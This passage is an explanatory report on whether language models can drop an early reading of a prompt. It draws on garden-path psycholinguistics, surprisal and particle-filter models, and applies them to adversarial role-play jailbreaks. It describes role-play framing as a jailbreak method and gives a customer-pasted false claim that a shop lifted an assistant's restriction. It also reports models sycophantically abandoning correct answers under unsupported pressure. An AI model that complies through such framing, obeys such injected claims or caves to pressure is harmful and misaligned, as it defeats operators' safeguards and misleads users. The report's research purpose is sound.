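# Can language models revise an early reading of a prompt when the framing is adversarial?

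## What it means to commit to a reading and to revise it

The opening of a garden-path sentence invites a grammatical analysis that a later word rules out. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) uses the example "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Up to "deer", most readers think the man is hunting the deer. But "ran" needs a subject, and "the deer" is the only candidate, so the deer ran and the sentence doesn't specify what the man hunted. "Ran" is the disambiguating word, and the repair it forces is called reanalysis. People slow down at this point, and many still believe afterwards that the man hunted the deer.

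Something similar can happen within a prompt, the text a person gives to a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Suppose a person asks a model to speak as a lighthouse keeper in a play set in 1890, who knows of nothing invented since. A page of stage directions follows. Near the end, the person writes that the play is off and that the text is now for a museum leaflet explaining how ships find their position today. If the model describes satellite navigation instead of continuing to answer as the keeper with lamps and foghorns, it has revised its early reading.

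People sometimes open a prompt with a story or a role because the model would refuse the same request in plain words. In those cases, it matters a good deal whether the model can abandon its first reading once later text shows that it was wrong.

Here, the frame is the part of a prompt that indicates what kind of situation the model is in, such as a story, a role or a test. Adversarial framing means choosing a frame to make a model do what it would refuse if asked plainly. Early commitment means settling on one interpretation before the text that decides between interpretations has appeared. Revision means giving up an earlier interpretation, and acting on the new one, because later text contradicts it, so a model that changes its answer at random or whenever anyone objects has not revised in this sense.

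Revising a reading of a prompt differs from revising a reading of a sentence in two ways. First, grammar settles the deer sentence, because it rules out any reading in which "the deer" is only the object of "hunted". No comparable rule settles whether a frame still applies. A line that cancels the play could itself be a line in the play, so a model that stays in character may have made a defensible guess. Second, an adversarial frame often hides nothing. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) point out in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* that the harmful request in a role-play attack can stay plainly visible throughout. A model that fails to drop a frame has therefore not necessarily misread anything.

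### How a causal language model reads

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. A token's vector at a given layer is its internal state there. By the upper layers, the state of "deer" can carry much more than the word's dictionary meaning, including the deer's role in the sentence.

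Information moves between tokens through a mechanism called attention. From each token's state the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token t, it compares t's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

output(t) = Σ a(t,s) · v(s), summed over s = 1, …, t

a(t,s) is proportional to exp( q(t) · k(s) / √d )

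Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum stops at t, which matters for revision because a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Models built this way are called causal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that they are designed this way because a model writes from left to right, so later tokens do not exist yet while it is writing.

The state of "deer", for example, depends only on "While the man hunted the deer". When "ran" comes in, the model computes a state for "ran" and leaves the state of "deer" as it was. Recomputing the state of "deer" would give the same numbers, because none of its inputs has changed, so keeping the earlier state is not a shortcut.

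Commercial systems take advantage of this. OpenAI's documentation describes a cache that saves the key and value vectors for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later request starts the same way. Anthropic's *prompt caching* page adds that a change anywhere in that beginning forces the system to recompute everything after it. Adding a correction at the end of a prompt therefore leaves all the earlier vectors in place, unlike editing the opening, which makes the model compute new ones.

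Causal models may still be able to revise an early reading, because the tokens after "ran" have their own states, which can encode the right analysis. As the model continues writing, it can draw on the old state of "deer", on the newer states, or on a mixture. Which of them it uses "cannot be decided from the architecture alone", as Ding writes, so it has to be measured. A model can also reread parts of the prompt by copying them into its reasoning, where the copied tokens attend to the whole of the original. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) start from the fact that one-way attention makes the order of a query matter, and they get the same effect by sending the prompt twice.

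Another option is to change the architecture. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists garden-path sentences among the cases where fixed states cause problems, and introduces a mechanism that keeps updating half of each token's keys as later text arrives. The standard design still uses fixed keys.

### Surprisal, and what commitment costs

To study commitment one needs a number for how badly a word fits what a reader expected. The usual one is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

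surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

With base 2 the unit is the bit; with the natural logarithm it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Take two invented probabilities for "ran" in the deer sentence, with and without a comma after "hunted":

With the comma: P = 1/4, so surprisal = 2 bits.
Without it: P = 1/64, so surprisal = 6 bits.

The difference of 4 bits is the garden-path effect, expressed in surprisal. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) traces the measure's use in reading research to the linguist John Hale, who proposed that reading times should follow the probabilities a parser assigns as it goes. Language models produce such probabilities for every token, so researchers use them to test the idea. The surprisal of a word made of several tokens is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, and *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) argues that such choices about which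 units to use and how to add them up affect the results considerably.

The example also shows how to quantify commitment. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) write the probability of the next word as an average over the possible analyses of the sentence so far, each weighted by its own probability. Suppose a reader without the comma puts 15/16 of the weight on "the man hunted the deer" and 1/16 on the analysis in which the deer starts a new clause. "Ran" is impossible under the first and has probability 1/4 under the second, so its overall probability is 1/16 × 1/4 = 1/64. The extra 4 bits are −log₂(1/16), which measures how little weight the reader had left on the correct analysis. An even split would have added 1 bit, and surprisal would be infinite for a reader who had dropped the correct analysis altogether.

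So commitment comes in degrees. Psycholinguists have argued for decades over whether people hold one analysis at a time or several, and Timkey and colleagues cite evidence that language models can hold several at once. Surprisal at "ran" doesn't measure whether the reader then revises, because a reader may be very surprised and repair the sentence perfectly, or hardly notice and keep the wrong reading.

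### Refusal, jailbreaks and attack success rate

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to give help it would normally refuse, and adversarial framing is one of several families of jailbreaks. An answer that isn't a refusal can still be harmless, for example when the model stays in character but talks around the subject and supplies nothing anyone could use. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore label answers as refusal, harmful compliance or other, where harmful compliance means giving the harmful help requested.

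Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful, compliant answer under a given attack method and judge. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. Papers report these rates to two or three digits and rank models by them, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a rate reported alone can mean little. The rate depends heavily on how many tries count as one attempt. One published attack drew 392 answers per request and was compared in its paper with a rival allowed only one. If a request has a 1% chance of success on a single try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98%.

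The judge's errors also matter. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each comply half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge overcounts compliance for one system and undercounts it for the other, so they score 60% and 46%. They also found that many requests in a set of 160 supposedly harmful ones broke no sensible policy, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without having been jailbroken.

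### Three things "revise" can mean

In the lighthouse example, one could test whether the model revised its reading in three ways. One could ask it whether the play is still on. One could examine its internal states to see whether its answer draws on those computed under the play or those computed after the cancellation. Or one could check only whether the leaflet mentions satellites. Each is a natural way to judge whether the model revised, but the three can give different results.

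A model can correctly report that its character doesn't know of something, yet still answer questions about it in character. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless role-play. They had six models play 40 real and fictional characters and asked, yes or no, whether the character knew of some person or thing outside its world. They then asked concrete questions about the same people and things, with five options, one of which was to decline. GPT-5.5 answered the yes-or-no question correctly 86.9% of the time but declined the concrete question only 45.2% of the time. The older GPT-4o answered the first correctly 91.3% of the time and declined the second 18.9% of the time.

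This is the reverse of a jailbreak, since the models slipped out of a role they should have kept. The test also somewhat overstates recognition, because the correct yes-or-no answer was always "no", and a model inclined to say "no" would score well without recognising anything. Han and colleagues also ran the two kinds of question separately, so no model contradicted itself within a single conversation. Still, a gap of 40 points or more is hard to attribute to these features of the test alone, so a model's answer about whether it has understood a frame is a poor guide to how it will behave.

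Models' reports are no better a guide to their internal states. Ding asked models "Did the man hunt the deer?" and separately measured how much the abandoned reading still influenced the text that came next. In the ten models that could answer the easy control questions, the correlation between the answers and this influence across sentences was between −0.30 and 0.15, although each measure was reliable on its own. Internal states and behaviour can also diverge. In the role-play attacks that Chowdhury and colleagues examined, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request itself, but refusals became less common.

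For safety, the behaviour matters most, because a model that complies with a harmful request causes harm even if it internally represents the request as harmful. The other two help explain why the model complied and what might fix it.

### Measuring recovery

If behaviour is what counts, we would want to know how much of a frame's effect a contradiction undoes. I devised the following formula for this report. None of the works cited here uses it, and the figures are invented.

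recovery = (framed − contradicted) / (framed − plain)

Each term is the rate of harmful compliance on the same requests, measured under the frame, under the frame followed by a contradiction, or with no frame. If a model complies with 5% of requests put plainly, 65% inside a story, and 25% when a later passage makes clear that the story was a pretext, recovery is (65 − 25) / (65 − 5) = 40/60, or two thirds. A value of 1 means the model is back to its plain behaviour, and 0 means the contradiction had no effect. The value is negative if the contradiction increases compliance, and above 1 if it leaves the model more cautious than it would be without a frame. When the frame had little effect to begin with, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is useless.

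If a judge makes the same kinds of error at the same rates in all three conditions, the errors cancel in the ratio. They don't cancel if the judge finds answers written in character harder to grade, which seems quite likely. Repeated attempts also distort the ratio badly. If the invented model gets ten tries per request, with the same chance on every try, the rates become roughly 40% for plain, 100% for framed and 94% for contradicted. Recovery drops from 67% to 9%, even though the model hasn't changed.

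A model may also change its answer simply because more text follows. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had models answer a question, showed them messages from six simulated peers, and asked again. Even when all six peers said only that they were unsure, the models changed 25.3% of their answers. A test of recovery therefore needs a control version in which the later text is about the same length but contradicts nothing.

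A test of revision also needs a version in which the later text is wrong, which is the control people are most likely to leave out. When all six peers gave the right answer, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models, corrected 98.2% of its mistakes. When all six gave the same wrong answer, it abandoned 95.5% of the answers it had got right. Without the second condition, it would have looked excellent at revising. Gemma-2-9B changed few of its answers in either condition, correcting 5.0% of its mistakes and giving up 18.4% of its right answers. Qwen follows whatever it read last, and neither model evaluates the later text on its merits.

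*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases by what the later message contains. In one, a user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, offering no evidence. In the other, the model gets a reference note that bears on the question. Of the four models tested, Llama-3.2-3B corrected the most errors when shown the note (64.1%) but also abandoned the most right answers under pressure without evidence (73.6%). Qwen3-8B corrected 53.7% of its errors and abandoned only 17.1% of its right answers. Ranking the models on correction alone would therefore favor the one most easily swayed by unsupported pressure. These are all small open models, well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the figures don't show how a current commercial assistant would behave, but such a ranking can mislead at any model size.

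Revising an early reading is riskier when it concerns the prompt's framing, because the opening of a prompt is often the trustworthy part. For example, a shop may instruct an assistant to handle only returns, and a customer may then paste in a message falsely claiming that the shop has lifted the restriction. A model trained to abandon its early reading whenever later text contradicts it would do well on tests of recovery from a misleading opening, but it would also believe the customer's false claim.

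## How people commit to a reading and revise it

### What the eyes do at the disambiguating word

In the early 1980s, psychologists disagreed about whether readers commit early to one analysis of an ambiguous phrase. Readers might choose one analysis and repair it if it fails, build all the possible analyses at once, or leave the phrase unattached until more text arrives. Frazier and Rayner (1982) tested these possibilities in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension* by recording the eye movements of 16 students.

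One test sentence was "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a very short distance to him." Readers tend to take "a mile" as the distance Jay jogs, which leaves "seems" without a subject. A matched version adds "this" before "seems", which makes that first reading correct. Half the versions had a longer ambiguous phrase, such as "a mile and a half", and none contained a comma.

Readers who build several analyses should slow down inside the ambiguous phrase however the sentence ends, because building them takes extra work. Readers who postpone the analysis should slow down just after the phrase in both versions, because that is when they do it. Readers who commit to one analysis should have trouble only where that analysis is wrong.

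The results were consistent with early commitment. The students read the ambiguous phrase about as fast as the words before it. On the next two words, they spent 102 milliseconds per letter in the long garden-path sentences and 63 in the matched versions, including rereading. The slowdown began with the first fixation (a single pause of the eye) on those words, which lasted 301 milliseconds, compared with 236 for the fixation just before it. In the matched versions, fixation time rose from 243 to 260 milliseconds, which was not a reliable increase.

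The recordings also showed how people repair a sentence. About half of all backward eye movements landed in the ambiguous phrase, and Frazier and Rayner saw no systematic word-by-word retracing. Some readers continued to the end with long fixations and short eye movements, then started again from the beginning. But readers could often tell where to look from the way the sentence failed, because "seems" needs a subject and a suitable noun phrase stands right before it.

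"The horse raced past the barn fell" means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. Readers who take "raced" as the main verb can't find a subject for "fell", and nothing near "fell" points back to their much earlier mistake. Frazier and Rayner suggest that this is why so many people fail to understand the sentence. If they are right, revision depends on how clearly a contradiction indicates its cause, as well as on how firmly the reader had committed to the first reading.

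Frazier and Rayner's experiment didn't rule out parallel reading altogether. They tested its simplest form and conceded that a version in which one analysis takes longer to reject could also produce an asymmetry. They occasionally asked the students about arbitrary details of the sentences, and the students nearly always answered correctly. On that evidence, a misled reader loses some time and then understands the sentence.

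### The rejected reading survives

Researchers revised that view after asking readers about the interpretation they should have dropped. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) gave students versions of the deer sentence and then asked whether the man hunted the deer. In one experiment, 36 students read whole sentences at their own pace and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. They wrongly answered "yes" 28.6% of the time after the garden-path sentence, compared with 10.7% after a control sentence, "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods".

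The students were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, so they probably weren't guessing. Wrong answers fell to 11.1%, about the level of the control, when the deer "paced in the zoo" instead of running into the woods. People seem more likely to drop their first reading when later text also makes it implausible than when only the grammar rules it out.

The students had revised part of their reading. In another experiment, 24 students read sentences such as "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor." They were wrong 11.7% of the time when asked whether the steak fell, and 62.1% of the time when asked whether Harry chewed it. They had made the steak the subject of "fell" but kept it as the object of "chewed", although the grammar allows only one of the two. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant found a similar gap in *When the LM misunderstood the human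 chuckled* (2025), where people correctly answered 95.4% of the simple questions and 37.0% of those about the misreading.

A reader who analysed the sentence correctly could still say "yes", because a man who is hunting with a deer nearby is probably hunting the deer. Much of the error rate comes from such inferences. When Christianson and colleagues reversed the clauses, so that the steak fell to the floor "as Harry chewed", nobody should have misread the grammar, yet 49.2% of answers were still wrong.

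To remove the inference they turned to verbs such as "dress" and "bathe". "Anna dressed" can only mean that she dressed herself, so a correct analysis of "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" leaves no room to guess that she dressed the baby. They compared such sentences with versions that reversed the clauses and, in a separate experiment, with versions that had a comma after the verb. Each experiment had 16 students. These are the shares of wrong "yes" answers:

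| Verb | Garden path | Clauses reversed | Garden path (second group) | With a comma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like "dress" | 65.6% | 12.5% | 57.3% | 11.5% |
| Like "hunt" | 75.0% | 49.0% | 71.9% | 41.7% |

The groups were small, but a drop of around 50 points in both comparisons is hard to explain unless people keep the abandoned reading itself. With verbs like "hunt", errors come from both the abandoned reading and ordinary inference, so the raw error rate overstates how much of that reading people keep.

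Christianson and colleagues, including Fernanda Ferreira, concluded that readers often stop at an interpretation that is "good enough". Ferreira developed this idea with several collaborators, proposing that people aim for a sensible meaning quickly and don't always check that it matches every word. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people answer "two" and overlook that it was Noah.

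Something similar happens with whole stories. Christianson and colleagues cite work by Johnson and Seifert in which a wrong detail still had some influence on readers after the story corrected it. A corrected story detail is more like a prompt's framing than a misread clause is, because it doesn't involve a rule of grammar.

### Why it survives

A "good enough" repair might go wrong because the reader builds a defective new analysis, or because the reader builds a sound one but fails to discard the old one. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013), in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, found a way to tell these apart, using a word that readers can understand only if they have built the new analysis.

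In one eye-tracking study, 24 students read sentences that began "After the bank manager telephoned David's father grew worried and gave himself …". The word "himself" has to refer to the subject of "grew" and "gave", which is David's father. Other versions replaced "father" with "mother", so that "himself" clashed with the subject. A reader can notice this clash only after making "David's mother" the subject. A reader whose analysis of the sentence is broken should have trouble at "himself" in every version, and "mother" shouldn't make the trouble much worse.

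The garden path slowed readers at "grew", as it usually does. They took 592 milliseconds to get past the word, including time spent looking back, compared with 350 when a comma prevented the misreading. The difficulty had largely gone by "himself", a few words later. When "himself" clashed with "mother", the clash slowed them by 120 milliseconds after a garden path and 118 without one. So readers had already revised their reading in enough detail to limit what the pronoun could refer to.

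The questions in this experiment did not ask about the misreading, so the results can't show that the same readers also kept the old analysis. To test whether readers keep it, Slattery and colleagues used pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence initially leads readers to think that Frank dried off a truck, and the second mentions him "drying himself off". Readers who have kept the truck analysis should find the second sentence awkward. From the two experiments together, the researchers concluded that readers build the correct structure but do not fully erase the earlier one.

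The old analysis also affects what people write next. Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006), in *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, had people read a garden-path sentence and then finish a new one from its opening words, such as "While the nurse washed". A completion is transitive if it gives the verb an object, as in "washed the baby". According to Ding, 33.6% of completions were transitive after a garden-path sentence and 29.1% after the same sentence with a comma. The difference is only 4.5 points, but a leading question can't have caused it by bringing the old analysis back to mind, because nobody asked about the first sentence.

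Researchers still dispute why the analysis stays available. Van Gompel and his co-authors considered both incomplete reanalysis and a memory of having once read the sentence that way. Ding points out that a garden path should encourage more sentences with objects if a structure stays active simply because the reader has used it, but fewer if readers learn from the failure of the object analysis. The human figures give only the net result, so both processes may be at work.

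### What the rival theories predict

Several kinds of theory can explain why people slow down at the word that resolves an ambiguity. Their predictions differ more about the effect of a longer ambiguous stretch before that word.

| Theory | Source of the difficulty | Effect of a longer ambiguous stretch |
|---|---|---|
| One analysis at a time, with repair | The reader has to find the mistake and fix it | More difficulty if there is more to undo |
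| Several ranked analyses | The favourite fails and a lower-ranked analysis has to replace it | Depends on how the added words change the ranking |
| Surprisal | The word was improbable | None, unless the added words change the probabilities |
| Self-reinforcing analyses | The favourite has grown strong and resists replacement | More difficulty, even if the added words are uninformative |

In Frazier and Rayner's theory, which is of the first kind, readers attach each new word to the clause they are already reading whenever the grammar permits, and otherwise prefer the simplest structure. In theories with ranked analyses, many clues affect the ranking, including how often a verb takes an object, how plausible the object is and whether there's a comma.

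In surprisal theory, the reader assigns a weight to every possible analysis, as in the earlier calculation for "ran", and the effort of processing a new word depends on how far it shifts those weights. In self-reinforcement theories, the stronger an analysis is, the more strength it gains, so a small early lead grows.

Most of these theories have trouble explaining why misreadings linger. Slattery and colleagues note that in traditional accounts, the reader either repairs the sentence completely or never notices the ambiguity, so no trace of a rejected reading should remain. They allow that in a system that ranks analyses, a demoted analysis could stay partly active, but they knew of no work on how that would affect later reading. Under surprisal theory, too, the disambiguating word should permanently eliminate the wrong analysis.

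### Does commitment harden with time?

Several early results suggested that the longer people hold a wrong analysis, the harder it is to give up. In Frazier and Rayner's garden-path sentences, lengthening the ambiguous phrase raised reading time from 57 to 68 milliseconds per letter. The longer phrase did not slow reading in matched sentences where the first analysis was correct. Frazier and Rayner favoured the explanation that readers work out meaning slightly after grammar. A reader who finds the error quickly therefore has only the structure to fix, while one who finds it later has already drawn a wrong meaning from it.

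Studies by Ferreira and Henderson (1991) suggest that the position of the main noun, not length alone, affects how easily people recover from a misreading. People judged "While the man hunted the brown and furry deer ran into the woods" about as easy as the version with plain "deer". They found it harder when the description followed the noun, as in "the deer that was brown and furry". In that order, the reader has already taken the deer as the object of "hunted" and keeps that reading for several more words.

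Christianson and colleagues found the same pattern in people's answers. When the noun came late in the phrase, 50.8% wrongly said that Harry chewed the steak, compared with 73.3% when it came early. When the clauses were reversed, which prevents the garden path, moving the noun made almost no difference (47.5% and 50.8%). This is good evidence that the longer people commit to a misreading, the more of it persists, since the two versions differ by only two words and the effect largely depends on the garden path.

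In 2004, Tabor and Hutchins reported that readers had more difficulty at the disambiguating word when the ambiguous part of the sentence was longer. They called this a digging-in effect and took it as evidence that a reading reinforces itself the longer a reader holds it. Surprisal theory has no such mechanism, so the effect looked like a way to choose between the two accounts.

### How a limited sample of analyses can dig in

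It turned out that digging-in doesn't require self-reinforcement. Levy, Reali and Griffiths showed in 2008 that it can also arise in a reader who follows the probabilities but can keep only a few analyses in mind. They modelled such a reader with a particle filter, a method for tracking uncertain hypotheses with a fixed number of guesses, called particles. Each particle is one analysis of the sentence so far. At every word, the filter goes through three steps:

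1. It weights each particle by how well that analysis predicted the word.
2. It draws a new set of particles from the old one, favouring those with more weight. It can draw the same particle repeatedly and miss others altogether.
3. It resets all the weights to be equal.

Analyses can disappear in the second step, resampling. Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) study its effects mathematically in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*. In one of their simulations, the reader initially gives the wrong analysis a probability of 0.8. The disambiguating word then has probability 0.004 under the wrong analysis and 0.5 under the right one. They use 25 particles, but the arithmetic is easier with five.

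Suppose that after "While the man hunted the deer", four particles have the man hunting the deer and one has the deer starting a new clause. The probability of "ran" is then

4/5 × 0.004 + 1/5 × 0.5 = 0.1032, which gives a surprisal of 3.28 bits.

Now add a word before "ran" that fits both analyses equally well. It provides no information, so all five particles keep the same weight, but the filter still draws a new set. Each draw picks the wrong analysis with probability 4/5, so the chance that the right one vanishes is

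(4/5)⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If the new set loses the one correct particle, the surprisal of "ran" rises by 4.69 bits to 7.97. If the set happens to gain a second correct particle, surprisal falls by less than 1 bit, to 2.30. On average, the new set still has one correct particle in five and the probability of "ran" is unchanged, but its average surprisal has risen to 4.52 bits.

The table continues the example and compares it with a sentence in which four of the five particles start out correct. The values are average surprisals in bits.

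| Uninformative words added | Most particles wrong | Most particles right | Garden-path effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.28 | 1.32 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 4.52 | 1.36 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 5.14 | 1.45 | 3.69 |

Adding two uninformative words nearly doubles the garden-path effect. The effect grows because more readers lose the right analysis by chance, although it looks as if their commitment were hardening. Holding an analysis has not strengthened it. A few readers lose the wrong analysis instead, but average surprisal still rises because it is so high for readers who lack the right one.

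Maina-Kilaas and Levy prove that, when the added words are uninformative, resampling can never lower average surprisal. They also derive an approximation for how much each step adds, in nats:

increase ≈ (1 / 2N) × average of (s / m)²

N is the number of particles, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the word's probability across the analyses in the current set. The ratio s/m is largest when the analyses disagree about the word and the favoured ones give it a very low probability, as happens in a garden path. The digging-in effect shrinks as N grows and would disappear with an unlimited number of particles. With 25 particles, the chance of losing the right analysis in the first draw is about 0.4%, and the formula gives an increase of roughly 0.11 bits.

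Methods that deliberately discard improbable analyses should show a digging-in effect at least as large as methods that lose analyses by chance. So if people reliably show the effect as they read, its size could indicate how many analyses they keep. If they don't, that would be evidence against theories in which readers regularly discard analyses, and against theories of self-reinforcement.

### Looking for digging-in as people read

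Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) then looked for the effect in *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects*. They used NP/Z sentences, in which a verb could take the following noun phrase (NP) as its object or take no object (Z, for zero). The deer sentence is one example, and another is "Before the recruiters could adapt the policy changed", which they lengthened by changing "the policy" to "the policy for hiring".

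Maina-Kilaas and Levy suspected a problem with the 2004 study by Tabor and Hutchins, which had always put the disambiguating word at the end of the sentence. People do extra work there, such as putting the whole meaning together, so a delay might have little to do with how firmly the reader had held the first analysis. Maina-Kilaas and Levy therefore included sentences that continued past the disambiguating word, for example with "for a second time".

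Their first experiment used the Maze task, in which people build up a sentence by choosing between two words at each position, only one of which fits. They can't move on without processing the current word, so a delay tends to appear where the difficulty arises. The 167 participants kept in the analysis took about 450 milliseconds longer to choose the disambiguating word when the sentence was a garden path. Lengthening the ambiguous stretch had no reliable effect on this delay. The analysis gave a 71% probability that it increased the delay at all, well below the study's 97.5% threshold.

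The trend was towards digging-in only when the disambiguating word ended the sentence, and the probability there was 97.4%, just below the threshold. When the sentence continued after that word, the trend was slightly in the opposite direction.

A second experiment, with 225 people, used the method of the 2004 study, in which readers press a button to reveal one word at a time. The garden path slowed reading by about 69 milliseconds in the middle of a sentence and 152 at the end. As before, the longer stretch tended to reduce the slowdown in the middle and increase it at the end, but neither trend was reliable. This analysis left out sentences whose comprehension question people got wrong, which might have removed some of the readers who were most stuck. Accuracy didn't differ reliably between conditions, though, so leaving those sentences out probably didn't hide a large effect.

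Particle filters predict difficulty beyond what the statistics of the language would produce, so Maina-Kilaas and Levy also estimated reading times from the surprisals of 16 language models as a baseline. For the Maze task, the models predicted a garden-path delay of about 155 milliseconds, a third of the actual delay. In sentences that continued past the disambiguating word, however, the models underestimated the difficulty of the long versions no more than that of the short ones. The part of the garden-path effect that surprisal misses therefore doesn't seem to grow with the length of the ambiguous stretch.

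These results seriously weaken the claim that commitment strengthens with each word, but they don't refute it. The experiments covered only one construction, and the reverse trends were too uncertain to establish the opposite effect. In the second experiment, the difference between the middle and the end of a sentence was just short of reliable. The recurring trend at the end of sentences also needs an explanation, which may have nothing to do with commitment.

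The results are compatible with the earlier findings about people's answers. Christianson and colleagues asked their questions after people had read the sentence, and Ferreira and Henderson relied on judgments of whole sentences. Maina-Kilaas and Levy note that digging-in has been easiest to find with measures like these, taken after the sentence is over. Committing to a wrong reading for longer may make people more likely to keep it without making the disambiguating word harder to process.

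### Longer frames

A long build-up can make a frame harder to drop because it contains more evidence for the frame. Ten pages of stage directions are stronger evidence than one line that a play is under way, so a sensible reader should need a clearer cancellation to think otherwise. Digging-in would be a separate effect, in which a longer build-up makes the frame harder to drop even if the extra text adds no evidence for it. People's reading times give little support for digging-in, but their answers afterwards give some.

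The particle filter gives no reason to expect digging-in in a language model, because a model doesn't draw a small sample of analyses and discard the rest. On the second experiment's sentences, the garden-path effect in the 16 models' surprisal was slightly smaller after a longer ambiguous stretch. But those stretches were only a few words longer, and a prompt's frame can run for pages. A test of whether length alone entrenches a frame would have to extend the opening without adding evidence for the frame, then measure both the model's surprisal at the contradiction and its final answer.

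## Do language models misread garden-path sentences?

Researchers have measured both surprisal and final answers for garden-path sentences, but usually in separate studies. Surprisal measures only how unexpected the disambiguating word was, while continuations, answers and paraphrases show which reading the model goes on to use.

### Surprise at the disambiguating word

Language models do show a garden-path effect, but a far weaker one than people. Much of the evidence comes from a reading experiment with 2,000 people that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. It covers three constructions, which can share nearly all their words:

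- "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm." This is the NP/Z type, like the deer sentence.
- "The girl found the lamb remained calm." The lamb looks like the thing she found, but what she found was that it remained calm. Linguists call this type NP/S, because a whole sentence (S) follows the verb.
- "The girl fed the lamb remained calm." Someone fed the girl lamb, and she remained calm. This is a reduced relative, like the horse that someone raced past the barn.

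People slow down most on reduced relatives and least on NP/S sentences. Timkey and colleagues explain how far models fall short, using GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. In reduced relatives, the disambiguating word and the two words after it carry about 4 bits more surprisal than in a version with "who was" before "fed". On ordinary sentences from the same experiment, each extra bit goes with roughly 2 milliseconds of extra reading time. GPT-2 therefore predicts a delay of

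4 bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms.

People took over 300 milliseconds longer.

One possible reason is that models keep more analyses available than people do, so the right one is usually still there when the disambiguating word arrives. To test this, Timkey and colleagues trained 20 models that predict a sentence's structure along with its words, and varied how many analyses a model kept at each word, from 1 to 1,000. Keeping fewer increased the garden-path effect, which was largest with roughly two to ten analyses but never came close to the human effect. With only one, the analyses were so poor that the models gave the disambiguating word a low probability in the control sentences too. The predicted delays were still far too small when the researchers removed every analysis that fitted the correct reading, and when they guaranteed that at least one was present.

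The earlier calculation for "ran" gave infinite surprisal for a reader who had dropped the correct analysis, because it treated the word as impossible under the wrong one. A trained model, however, gives every word some probability, even one that the grammar forbids, and Timkey and colleagues trace the shortfall to this.

Moderate surprisal also doesn't prove that a model kept the correct analysis. Suppose one model gives the correct analysis a weight of 1/16, and "ran" has probability 1/4 under that analysis. Another model has dropped the analysis entirely but still gives "ran" a probability of 1/64. The surprisal is 6 bits in both models, but only the first still has the correct analysis available.

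Timkey and colleagues conclude that human difficulty probably includes a separate repair process. In an earlier eye-tracking study, Timkey and others found that surprisal accounts for the garden-path effect when readers don't look back, but greatly underestimates how often they look back. Rereading may therefore explain some of the extra reading time that surprisal doesn't predict, and a causal model can't reread in a single pass through a prompt.

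Still, further training can reduce the shortfall. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 further so that its surprisals matched human reading times on garden-path sentences, then tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs. The table gives the share of the human slowdown that the smallest GPT-2 captured at the word after the disambiguating one.

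| Construction | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced relative | 7% | 73% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% |

The method couldn't reproduce every kind of reading difficulty. It captured at most 22% of the extra time people need for clauses like "the reporter that the senator attacked", a delay most researchers attribute to memory. But training a model's surprisal to match people's doesn't show that ordinary models process sentences as people do. Yoshida and colleagues worry that surprisal theory may become impossible to refute if any training is allowed.

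### Surprise and revision are different quantities

Surprisal combines the improbability of a word with the change that the word forces in the reader's analysis. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, describe a way to separate them:

surprisal = shift in the analyses + improbability of the word under the new analysis

In the deer sentence without a comma, the correct analysis had 1/16 of the weight before "ran" and all of it afterward, a shift of log₂(16) = 4 bits. Under the correct analysis, "ran" had probability 1/4, which adds 2 bits for the total of 6 calculated earlier. The word "table" in "The dog chased the table" is also surprising, but it hardly changes the structure.

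Zhou and colleagues measured the shift directly, using a parser that assigns probabilities to sentence structures and updates them after each word. Their measure fitted human reading times on garden-path sentences better than surprisal did. This supports the idea that changing their analysis of a sentence takes people extra time, beyond any delay caused by an unlikely word.

### Models that see both sides of a word

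A causal model has to predict "ran" before it gets to "into the woods". Masked models, such as Google's BERT, learn to fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides. In *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, Baitalik and Datta (2026) compared the two kinds on 100 garden-path sentences, each with a matched control. For the masked models, they hid one word at a time and took the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word.

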